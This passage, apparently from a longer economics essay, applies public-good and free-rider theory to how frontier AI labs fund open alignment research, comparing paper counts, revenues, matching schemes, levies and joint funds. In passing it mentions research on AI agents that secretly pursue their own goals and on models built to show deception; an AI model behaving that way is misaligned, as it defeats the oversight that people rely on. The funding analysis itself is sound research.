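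Reciprocity can also explain the usual decline, because most people give a little less than they expect others to give. If everyone gives 50 per cent in the first round and then nine tenths of the previous round's average, they give only 19 per cent by the tenth round, even though they are all still willing to cooperate.

Some giving probably comes from confusion. Li and Noussair describe an experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues in which many people gave more when computer players gave more, even though the computers couldn't benefit. Li and Noussair think confusion played only a modest part in their own results because their student participants had been in many experiments before.

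If people gave only because they didn't yet understand the game, they should stop giving with practice. Isaac and colleagues tested this with one group of ten who had already played three games. Over 60 rounds with a return of 0.3, their giving fell from 51 to 19 per cent. In two groups that played 40 rounds, it fell from 58 to 7 per cent. Giving fell faster in shorter games, so players seem to have considered how many rounds remained as well as learning from earlier rounds. With so few groups, this evidence is suggestive at best.

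### Chinese Wikipedia and online forums

When the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China in 2005, the Chinese-language edition lost many of its readers and editors. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that contributors who weren't blocked cut their contributions by 42.8 per cent on average. In the Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model, they would have given more to make up for part of the loss.

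Zhang and Zhu's explanation is that contributors get social benefits from their work that grow with the size of the group. The block may also have left contributors less to respond to, since people often write by correcting and extending what others have written. *Forum Size and Content Contribution per Person*, a field experiment on a large online course, supports both ideas. People in larger forums posted more on average than people in smaller ones, but they didn't ask more questions. The increase was in replies and other conversation, mostly from a subset of socially responsive students.

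Alignment research shares some of these features. A paper on detecting deception earns its writers more credit if more labs can use it, and researchers with more colleagues elsewhere have more results to build on. More labs could therefore encourage open research, an effect the model leaves out. But much of the credit goes to the researchers rather than to shareholders, so the effect on a lab's budget would depend on how much influence its researchers have.

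### From students to companies

The amounts students give in experiments are a poor guide to what a company would give. A student can give away half of a small payment without answering to anyone, but a manager spends investors' money and may have to justify the decision to a board. Companies also have staff to work out what a contribution will earn, so less of their giving should come from confusion. A founder who cares about safety may still give despite these pressures, but an experiment with anonymous students can't show how often that happens.

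The effect of the return seems more likely to carry over to labs, because it doesn't depend only on generosity. A company that gets back 75 cents of benefit for each dollar it spends needs only another 25 cents of benefit, such as help with recruiting, to break even, while a company that gets back 2 cents needs another 98. Adding labs is therefore more likely to reduce giving if the newcomers reduce the existing labs' share of the benefit.

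Reciprocity may also carry over to labs, in a more calculating form, since they deal with each other repeatedly and can stop publishing if their rivals do. In the experiments, everyone knows in advance which round is the last, and even pairs cut their giving sharply in that round. Labs have no agreed final round, but if a lab came to believe that the next model would decide the race, it would be in a similar position.

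Experiments in which students play competing sellers may be a better guide to whether rivals can restrain themselves. According to Nosenzo and colleagues, two sellers often hold back output or keep prices high. Restraint is harder with more sellers, who tend to produce even more than the theory predicts. An agreement among labs to slow down would probably be closer to these experiments than to the standard public-good game, because a rival could profit directly from another lab's restraint. In the public-good game, a player who keeps tokens harms the others only by not contributing them.

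Most of these experiments also prevent players from talking or punishing free riders, and Jin and colleagues found that communication and sanctions were among the strongest aids to cooperation. Weimann and colleagues argue that anonymous games misrepresent small groups because their members normally know each other and talk. Three labs that know each other and talk might cooperate better than three anonymous students.

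A large group size may do more harm when a group tries to set up rules than when its members only decide how much to give. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let groups create institutions that could punish free riders. These attempts were about 45 per cent more likely to fail in larger groups, although individual preferences were similar. People who stayed out of the institution were also more reluctant to change their minds in larger groups. This supports Olson's argument that larger groups are harder to organise, though the giving experiments mostly don't support his view that members of larger groups contribute less.

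The group-size experiments also give every player the same number of tokens and the same return. Frontier labs differ widely in resources and in how much they gain from alignment research, so evidence on whether the largest lab funds most of it has to come from the labs themselves.

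## Does the pattern of alignment research across labs fit the theory?

If the theory is right, a few labs should supply most of the open alignment research and some should supply none. Among labs that care equally about safety, the larger ones should devote a larger share of their resources to it. Each lab should contribute less when the others contribute more. Labs disclose very little about what they spend on alignment, so the closest available test is to count their papers. A few labs publish nearly all of the papers, but ranking labs by number of papers doesn't match ranking them by size, and there is hardly any evidence of how one lab's effort affects another's.

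### Who publishes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the fullest count. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

| Technical safety papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
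|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 127 |

A paper counts if it could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. That covers interpretability, methods for supervising very capable systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, and unlearning, which means making a model worse at some dangerous task. The count excludes capability research, papers on hallucinations, and model cards, which are the documents labs publish to describe new models. Because the count includes work on misuse, it is somewhat broader than alignment.

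Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025. The institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and did its own search for papers from xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies. The zeros therefore come from a different search than most of the other figures, and a change of two or three papers from one year to the next means little.

Three labs wrote 90 per cent of the papers, and four of the nine wrote none. The theory predicts this lopsided pattern, but it isn't strong evidence for free riding, because a few organisations dominate many kinds of research, whether or not the results are free to everyone. A company that publishes little research of any kind will also publish little about safety.

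The top three labs also share the work more evenly than the theory suggests. Anthropic wrote 36 per cent of the papers, Google DeepMind 31 per cent and OpenAI 22 per cent. In the running example, the largest lab pays 87.5 per cent of the total, and it pays everything if labs are less generous. If labs get a small private benefit from giving, its share is still 67 per cent. Either labs benefit considerably from publishing safety research themselves, or their spending differs much more than their paper counts.

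### Other ways of counting

The order changes if only conference papers count. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 safety papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. OpenAI researchers wrote or co-wrote 74, and Anthropic researchers 51. A language model picked out the safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 accepted papers, and a full-text search then linked them to organisations.

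Anthropic probably does worse on this measure because it was founded only in 2021 and publishes much of its alignment work on its own website. Lab researchers also often co-author papers that others lead. Google DeepMind led only 42 of the conference papers, while MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, led 48.

The language model found 2,328 safety papers at the conferences. Even if no two of the three labs ever shared a paper, they contributed to only about a tenth of these. Many of the rest come from universities. In the Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model, this outside work gives each lab a reason to do less.

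The labs' own publication lists give a rough idea of what share of its research each lab devotes to safety, which neither count shows. A language model sorted 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title. In this sample, the safety share fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly in these years, so a falling share would be the opposite of what the theory predicts for a lab that gets richer.

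That result is shaky, though. The list for Anthropic left out posts that appeared only on its separate alignment blog, and DeepMind's list includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models. More seriously, labs keep most of their capabilities research secret, so safety can make up a far larger share of their publications than of their research. A lab that published more about its products would seem to care less about safety even if its safety team hadn't changed.

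An older survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It included papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked there. The total comes to 2.6 papers a month, close to the 2.3 a month for the same three labs in the Future of Life Institute's figures for 2023 and 2024. The two counts differ on which lab publishes most.

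### Does size explain the ranking?

Size is easier to measure for some of these companies than for others. Google's parent company and Meta each take in well over $100 billion a year, mostly from advertising. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to press reports of its accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to above $9 billion by January 2026.

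The theory predicts that if all labs cared equally about safety, Google would publish the most and Meta would come second. OpenAI and Anthropic would publish little or nothing, because both would be far below the contribution threshold set by Google's resources. Google ranks high, as predicted, but Meta published only a fifth as many papers as Anthropic.

Anthropic is now one of the largest companies on the list. A 2026 funding round valued it at $965 billion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, according to the news site iAfrica. But 38 of Anthropic's 46 papers came out before 2026, while the company was still much smaller. In 2025 it published 20 safety papers and OpenAI published nine, though Anthropic had perhaps a third of OpenAI's revenue.

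The model gives a rough idea of how much more Anthropic would have to care. If a lab puts weight a on ln G, it contributes until a times what it keeps for itself equals total funding. For any two contributors, then,

a₁ × x₁ = a₂ × x₂.

If a lab gives away only a small part of its resources, w, the amount it keeps, x, is close to w. If OpenAI had about 3.3 times Anthropic's resources in 2025, both would contribute only if Anthropic put about 3.3 times as much weight on total funding as OpenAI did. If Anthropic put only twice as much weight on it, OpenAI would provide all the funding, and at four times as much, Anthropic would.

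Concern for safety is unlikely to offset size so exactly, and to do so for Google DeepMind as well. More likely, the three labs also get a private benefit from doing the research, so each keeps funding it however much its rivals contribute.

### Does concern for safety explain it?

Differences in the labs' concern about AI risk fit the ranking better than differences in their size. Delaney and colleagues point out that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, the three labs at the top of the table. Mistral published nothing. According to the Future of Life Institute, its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them.

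If a lab's concern is supposed to explain why it publishes alignment papers, the papers can't also be the evidence of that concern. The institute's safety grades have the same problem, because the experts who gave them had seen the paper counts. Founding motives, public statements and legal structure are better evidence, though companies can change all three.

Meta is the clearest case of a rich company that does little. It could afford as much alignment research as any of its rivals except perhaps Google. The institute found that Meta had no mentoring programme or grants for outside safety researchers, and that it published one safety paper in 2025. Its output has recovered a little, with three papers in the first five months of 2026, and its overall place in the index rose from sixth to fourth. A free rider with Meta's resources fits the theory only if it cares much less than the others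 about total funding, or gets much less out of doing the research itself.

xAI is harder to interpret, because it is smaller as well as less active. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at roughly $250 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's later valuation. That might put it below the threshold. But Anthropic published 11 papers in 2024, when its revenue was well below $4 billion a year, so a lab doesn't need to be worth a trillion dollars to take part. The institute also reports that xAI was a benefit corporation for about a year before it quietly dropped that status in May 2024. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Lack of interest seems at least as good an explanation as lack of money.

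Anthropic's larger stake in safer AI could account for part of its lead over Google and Meta in publishing safety research. About 85 per cent of its revenue comes from business customers, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, and a business that hands its work to an AI system may pay more for one that behaves predictably. But Mistral also depends on selling AI and published no safety research, so that dependence isn't enough to make a lab publish it.

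If concern keeps Anthropic at the top, total output depends on whether that concern lasts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, describes some protection against investor pressure. A trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors, and the founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. But the founders may also change their minds. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

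### Research that also helps the business

The topics of the papers give some support to the idea that labs benefit privately from safety research. Of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, 31 were about better ways of training models on human feedback. Researchers first developed this training as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so labs have commercial reasons to work on it. Another 19 papers were about interpretability, ten were about making models robust to unusual inputs, and nine were about safety evaluations.

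Only one paper was about model organisms, which are small demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour that researchers create to study it. None was specifically about the risks from AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues considered three business reasons for safety research: reputation, regulation, and making products more useful. They didn't expect these reasons to become much stronger for model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or designing systems that are safe from the start. They suggested that governments, charities or academics might have to pay for research on these topics.

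One would expect this pattern if labs mainly fund research that benefits them. Free riding would then do the most damage to the topics with the weakest private benefit. The pattern is better evidence for the theory than the ranking of labs, because the same three companies had the money and researchers for all of the topics and chose some over others.

There are at least two reasons for caution. First, some topics may have had few papers because they were new, and labs have since taken up some of them. Anthropic's programme for outside fellows and a mentoring programme it runs with OpenAI both cover model organisms. Second, academics have also published little on these topics, even though they don't sell chatbots. Only five of the 2,328 conference papers were about model organisms and 45 about interactions between AI systems. The true numbers are higher, because much of this work appears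 in reports and blog posts instead.

### What labs disclose about money and staff

To test whether larger labs give a larger share of their resources to open alignment research, we would need to know what each lab spends on it, and the available figures don't come close to showing that. The Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff their safety research teams had. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Anthropic and Meta named teams instead, and OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including interpretability, safety oversight and the automation of alignment research.

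Z.ai's answer also shows why counting safety staff could mislead. The company's safety team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing the model's safeguards. That is mostly a private good, so a lab can have a safety team and still contribute nothing to shared research.

The securities filing gives much better information about Anthropic's size than about its safety work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone, revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. The compute figure is a very high upper limit on what the company could have spent on computing for alignment. If 5 per cent had gone to safety, the share that *Prizes, Shared Hazard,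 and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes for racing labs, the amount would be about $450 million in six months, and at 1 per cent it would be about $90 million. The paper counts do not help to show which share is closer to the truth.

The amounts that labs do announce are mostly small grants to outside researchers. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an international alignment fund in February 2026, which is about 0.02 per cent of its reported costs for 2025. Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety research gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. These grants are probably a minor part of either lab's alignment spending, since its own researchers and chips cost far more.

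### Why papers are a poor measure of money

One paper may take a single researcher a few weeks, while another may need a large team and a lot of computing power. Such differences in cost could change the ranking. If the average safety paper cost just over 15 per cent more at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, Google DeepMind would be the largest funder. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if its average paper cost about 65 per cent more than Anthropic's.

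Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold between July 2025 and the spring of 2026, when it passed $47 billion a year. It kept publishing safety papers at about the same rate, with 20 in 2025 and eight in the first five months of 2026. In the model, a contributor whose resources grew this much would give far more. Perhaps Anthropic spent most of the new money on chips and products. Or its safety spending may have grown without raising the number of papers, since papers often come out many months after a lab hires the people who write them, and each one may use more compute than before. The data can't show which explanation is right.

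Labs also contribute in ways that a count of papers doesn't include. Since December 2025, OpenAI has run a blog for alignment work in progress, on topics such as training AI agents to report their own misbehaviour. Software tools like Petri can be worth more to other labs than most papers. Some of the companies with no safety papers release their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can study the models. DeepSeek also releases versions of its models from partway through training. These companies have commercial reasons for releasing weights, and doing so makes misuse easier, but it also greatly helps safety researchers who have no frontier model of their own.

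Labs also keep some safety research private, and Delaney and colleagues give several reasons for this. Methods that also improve capabilities could help competitors or foreign governments. A paper about defending a model may show attackers how to get past the defence. Sometimes staff don't want to spend time writing a paper. Secrecy also varies by topic, because interpretability papers are fairly harmless while some work on attacks and defences is risky to publish. Labs may therefore spend much more on attacks and defences than their papers suggest.

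Secret work should be left out when measuring who supplies the public good, but not when measuring how much a lab cares about safety. A company could spend heavily on making its own models safe, publish nothing, and look exactly like a company that spends nothing. The difference between the two may matter little to everyone else until one of them has an accident.

### Does one lab do less when another does more?

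The theory's most distinctive claim is that labs' contributions offset each other. If labs give only a small part of their resources, as they surely do, a contributing lab should cut its own funding by nearly one unit for every unit the others add.

The figures for 2024 and 2025 closely match this. Anthropic's output rose from 11 papers to 20, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together published nine fewer in 2025 than in 2024. The total for all nine companies went from 40 to 41. But the pattern doesn't hold in the other years. Between 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all published more, and the total nearly doubled. If the pace of early 2026 continued all year, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would each publish more than in 2025, and Anthropic would publish about the same amount. With so few years and such small numbers, the match in 2025 could easily be chance.

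Even a longer series wouldn't settle the matter, because other causes also affect how much the labs publish. A new method or a frightening incident might lead all the labs to publish more, which would hide any offsetting. Staff moving between labs can make output look offsetting when it isn't. 苗 (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, describes how OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, moved to Anthropic and built an alignment team there. If Anthropic then published more papers and OpenAI fewer, the reason could be that some of the same people were writing them at a different company.

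A lab can also cut back for reasons that have little to do with free riding. Leike complained that computing power and other resources at OpenAI had gone to product teams. Six senior safety leaders left the company in the two years to July 2026. In February 2026, it closed the smaller team that followed Superalignment and moved its six members into research and product groups. 苗 attributes the turmoil at the leading labs to competition, which makes safety a burden that slows releases. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said a later change that put all the safety teams under one research executive would bring safety into important decisions earlier. Neither explanation depends on anyone at OpenAI expecting Anthropic to do the work instead.

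In theory, research outside the labs might also crowd out their own. The number of safety papers accepted at the three main conferences doubled from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025, while the labs' total in the institute's count hardly changed. The labs may have held back because others were doing more, or academic interest may simply have grown faster than the labs' teams.

A convincing test would need yearly spending figures and a change in one lab's budget unrelated to the other labs, such as a cut after a lost lawsuit. No such study of AI labs seems to exist.

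Labs' written policies are the most direct evidence of how they respond to one another, but they concern caution rather than research. Anthropic's safety policy originally committed it to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. In 2026 it replaced this with a commitment that depends on what its competitors do and whether it still has a significant lead. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that it won't slow down alone.

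Under these policies, a lab may do less when its rivals do less, the opposite of what the Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model predicts for funding. The policies are closer to the conditional cooperation that people show in experiments, or to the matching that the weakest-link rule produces. This doesn't contradict the model, because a lab loses its lead by pausing but usually not by publishing an alignment paper. The same lab might match its rivals' caution and still leave some of the alignment research to them.

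## Which arrangements would raise total funding?

An arrangement can raise total funding by making it cheaper or more rewarding for a lab to give, or by requiring a lab to give more than it would choose to. Many joint projects do neither. If labs pay into a shared fund with money they would have spent on open research anyway, the total stays the same, just as it does when money moves between contributors.

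### Sharing the cost of every gift

If two labs with resources of 100 each decide alone, their total funding, G, is 66.7. Suppose they agree to split the cost of every gift equally. One more unit of research now costs a lab only half a unit, so it gives until the amount it has left, x, equals G/2 instead of G. Since each lab has 100 − G/2 left, this happens when G is 100, the efficient level. Each lab's payoff, x × G, rises from 4,444 to 5,000.

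| Part of each gift that the other lab pays | Total funding | Each lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 4,444 |
| 10% | 71.4 | 4,592 |
| 25% | 80.0 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 100.0 | 5,000 |
| 75% | 133.3 | 4,444 |

Even a small match helps. With a 75 per cent match, each lab is mostly spending its rival's money, and the two labs buy more research than is worthwhile for them. Faias and colleagues cite a result by Liu that small matching grants leave everyone better off if all the parties already contribute. If some parties are free riders, the grants may or may not leave everyone better off.

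Labs with unequal resources need to pay unequal shares if they are all to want the same total. If the three labs in the running example pay 50, 30 and 20 per cent of every gift, all three want a total of 100. This is a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each party pays a fixed share of the cost and, at those shares, all want the same amount. Each lab then gives half its resources, as under the earlier rule, which the smallest lab would reject.

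Buchholz and colleagues prove that a contributor gains from moving to such an equilibrium if its share of the cost doesn't rise. The largest lab would therefore gain, because its share of the cost would fall from 87.5 to 50 per cent. If there were just two labs with this payoff, both would gain only if each had between four ninths and five ninths of their combined resources. The largest and middle labs alone would not both gain, because the middle lab has 37.5 per cent of their combined resources.

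The earlier split of 64, 24 and 12 per cent, which all three labs prefer to voluntary giving, would need a cap on total funding. The smallest lab would pay only 12 per cent of each unit, so it would like a total of 167, but the largest lab could not afford its share of that total.

### Who sets the rates, and what labs would have to verify

According to Faias and colleagues, Hal Varian showed in 1994 that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other's giving, and that the best subsidy rates produce a Lindahl equilibrium. Under some conditions, the labs can arrive at those rates by themselves.

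Suppose that two labs fund research with money, that each unit costs 1, and that G units are worth 10√G in money to each lab. Without subsidies they fund 25 units in total, for example 12.5 each. If the first lab offers to pay 10 per cent of the second lab's costs, the lower price leads the second lab to fund 30.9 units, and the first lab funds none of its own. The first lab's bill drops from 12.5 to 3.1. The second lab is worse off, so it has reason to make an offer of its own.

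Each lab can now buy research either by funding a unit itself at the subsidised price or by paying part of the cost of a unit that its rival funds. It raises the share it offers to pay until both options cost it the same, which happens when each lab pays half of the other's costs. Total funding is then 100, and each lab's net gain is 50 instead of 37.5.

This process doesn't give a lab a reason to join. If the benefit were split 60 to 40, the lab with the smaller stake would net 40 under the subsidies but 48 by free riding. With three or more labs, each would also prefer that somebody else pay the subsidies.

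*A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) describes a related scheme that covers a wider range of spillovers, including pollution as well as public goods. The parties must know the size of the benefits and costs they create for one another, although the scheme also works if they adjust naively, step by step. In *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities and Public Goods*, the regulator doesn't need that information.

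AI labs would probably find it harder to verify spending than to estimate benefits. If two labs split the cost of every gift and one reports 10 of spending on its product as open alignment research, its rival pays 5 of that. Anyone can check that a paper exists, but not how many staff hours or chips went into it. An auditor would need access to both labs' accounts and a rule for counting training methods that also improve a lab's products. Matching only grants to outside researchers would be easier to check, though a lab might cut its own research to pay for them.

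### Conditional and unconditional promises

Labs could also make binding promises about their own giving, but an unconditional promise can lower total funding. Suppose one of the two labs with 100 can fix its alignment budget before the other decides. Each unit it promises makes its rival give half a unit less, so it does best to promise nothing. The rival then gives 50, and total funding is 50 instead of 66.7.

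Conditional promises can raise total funding. If two labs each promise to give 50 provided the other does too, and both go back to deciding alone if either refuses, each lab gets 5,000 by accepting and 4,444 by refusing. Both therefore have reason to accept, which brings total funding to 100.

One lab binding itself can be enough to raise total funding, but the terms may be lopsided. The first lab could commit to give 26 if the second gives 74, and nothing otherwise. The second lab would get 2,600 by accepting and 2,500 by refusing and funding research alone. Total funding would again be 100.

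### Outside money as a gift or as a match

Suppose a foundation in the running example has 10 to spend on alignment. If it funds research directly, the total rises by only 3.3, because the contributing labs give less. If it instead adds about 19 cents to every dollar that labs give, the total rises by the full 10. The match makes research cheaper for labs, so they want more of it, but they can also get any given amount by giving less. With this payoff the two effects cancel out, and the labs' own gifts stay at 53.3.

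The difference between a match and an outright gift is larger if labs care less about alignment. With the smaller weight of 1/19 on ln G, an outright gift of 1 raises total funding by 0.05, while the same money given as a match raises it by 1. With other payoffs, a match could add somewhat more or less.

### Payments from labs that give nothing

Free riders can gain by agreeing to give money to contributors, a finding that Faias and colleagues credit to Cornes and Sandler (2000). Suppose m free riders each hand over one unit. Let k be the rise in total funding when contributors have one more unit of resources, and x what each free rider keeps. Each free rider then gains if

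m × k × (x/G) > 1.

The left side is the value of the extra research to one free rider, and the right side is the amount that free rider paid. Each free rider contributes one unit but benefits from the research bought with all m units, so the condition gets easier to meet as the number of free riders grows. Faias and colleagues connect this with Andreoni's result that in a large population nearly everyone is a free rider.

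In the running example, k is a third and x/G is 0.75 for the smallest lab, so m must be more than four. With five such labs each paying 1, total funding would rise from 53.3 to 55, and each small lab's payoff would rise from 2,133 to 2,145. The contributors' payoffs would rise more, from 2,844 to 3,025.

These numbers depend heavily on how generous the contributors are. With the smaller weight, the largest lab spends only a twentieth of any extra money on alignment, and it would take 48 labs with resources of 40 to make the payments worthwhile. The recipient would spend the rest on its own uses, including capabilities, and a rival could refuse to pay for that reason alone.

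Free riders would do better to top up the contributors' gifts, because each unit they paid would then add a full unit of research. Two such labs would therefore be enough in the running example, and three with the smaller weight.

### Levies and minimum contributions

Suppose a regulator requires the three labs to put a fixed percentage of their resources into open alignment research, but lets them give more if they wish.

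| Required share of resources | Amount required | Total funding | Rise above the voluntary 53.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 54.0 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 20 | 55.0 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 50 | 62.5 | 9.2 |
| 33.3% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 100 | 100.0 | 46.7 |

At a required rate of 5 per cent, the largest lab owes 5 and the middle lab 3. Both would give more than that anyway, so their requirements add nothing to the total. Only the smallest lab's 2 is new money, and the other two labs together cut their gifts by two thirds of that amount. A minimum contribution of 5 from every lab has a similarly small effect, raising the total to 55. Once the rate passes a third, even the largest lab gives no more than it must, and every further unit required adds a full unit to the total.

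A levy has to be large only if labs already give a lot voluntarily. With the smaller weight on ln G, voluntary funding is 5, and a levy of 1 per cent raises it by 0.05. But above about 2.6 per cent no lab gives more than the levy requires, and a levy of 5 per cent reaches the efficient total of 10. In Andreoni's experiment people offset about 70 per cent of a compulsory contribution, so a small levy might add more than the theory predicts.

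Even a levy of 1 per cent of revenue would raise a lot of money from a leading lab. Anthropic would owe about $163 million for the first half of 2026. The levy's designers would have to define open alignment research carefully, for the same reason as with matching. They would probably also have to charge small labs a lower rate to avoid leaving them worse off.

### When labs deal with each other repeatedly

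Labs that can't sign a binding agreement may still keep to an informal one if breaking it has consequences later. Suppose equal labs with resources of 100 each agree to give 50 a year, the efficient amount. If one gives less, all of them go back to voluntary giving the next year and stay there for good. The threat is believable because, once the others have gone back, no lab gains by doing anything else.

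With two labs, cheating raises a lab's payoff from 5,000 to 5,625 for one year and lowers it to 4,444 in every later year. A lab therefore does better not to cheat if it values next year's payoff at least 53 per cent as much as this year's. This threshold rises to 58 per cent with four labs, then falls towards 50 per cent as more join. In a larger group, a lab gains more by cheating but also loses more afterwards, because voluntary giving falls further short of the efficient level.

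According to *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014), Paul Pecorino proved in 1999 that such cooperation can survive even in an infinitely large group. He assumed that members can see what everyone gives and that everyone is always able to give. Wang and Zudenkova drop both assumptions. In their model, each member can contribute only in some periods, and nobody else knows which. One contribution is enough to provide the good. Members see only whether the good was provided, and if it wasn't, they all stop contributing for a time.

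This could describe labs that sometimes have an alignment result worth publishing. A lab that withholds its result escapes punishment if another lab publishes that year, which is more likely in a large group. But a large group is also worth more to its members, because a lab with no result can usually rely on another lab's.

For example, suppose each lab has a 30 per cent chance of a useful result each year, gains nothing directly by publishing it, and values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's. Suppose also that a breakdown is permanent. The last row of the table gives the highest cost of publishing at which labs still publish, as a percentage of what the result is worth to a lab that has none.

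| | 2 labs | 3 labs | 5 labs | 7 labs | 10 labs | 15 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts visible: weight needed on next year | 53% | 57% | 57% | 56% | 54% | 53% |
| Results hidden: highest cost of publishing | 18% | 29% | 36% | 32% | 18% | 4% |

When labs can't tell whether a silent rival has a result to publish, cooperation is easiest with about five labs. In small groups, cooperation can easily end by chance. With two labs, there is a 49 per cent chance each year that neither has a result, and cooperation then ends even though neither cheated. With fifteen, a lab that withholds a result will almost certainly go unpunished.

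The threat also works only if labs expect the race to last. If a lab thinks the race has a 50% chance of ending each year, it can value next year's profit at no more than half of this year's. That is too little to sustain efficient giving in a group of any size, even if gifts are fully visible.

### The funds that exist

The longest-running joint fund is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with over $10 million. The money came from the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and from philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

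The fund's second round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from December 2025. One project is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. Several others concern biological or cyber threats, so only part of the money supports alignment. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects and has mentioned no new contributions.

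The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is larger. The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million from backers that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several public agencies. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) is about a fifth of that. The first round drew more than 800 applications, and after expert review the Institute funded 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

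OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant funds more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted and gives the company no influence over which projects are chosen. It also argues that labs have no advantage over independent researchers in many kinds of useful inquiry. If so, a lab that moved money from its own staff to such a fund could get more research for the same total spending.

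The Forum, the Institute and OpenAI describe these two funds without mentioning matching or any payment that depends on what another lab gives. In the model, the funds work like the foundation's outright gift, and labs that contribute can offset them by spending less in-house. The funds also provide little basis for repeated dealing. The Institute had promised another round for summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

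Newer joint funds have at most two frontier labs among their backers. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org. Google DeepMind is the only frontier lab among the funders, but the money is for research on the risks from AI systems interacting with each other, a subject labs had neglected. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation together committed $15 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). That money is for mathematicians who evaluate research produced by AI, not for alignment.

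A planned standards body might eventually do some of the checking that matching or a levy requires. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three labs intend to model the body on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it would accredit auditors and spell out how labs should carry out their voluntary safety commitments.

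The body's membership rules are undecided, and 李 reports that its first evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. If the body charged its founders a levy for alignment research, the three companies that already publish nine tenths of the safety papers counted by the Future of Life Institute would pay it. They could do so by cutting their open research, unless the levy exceeded what they now spend on that research.
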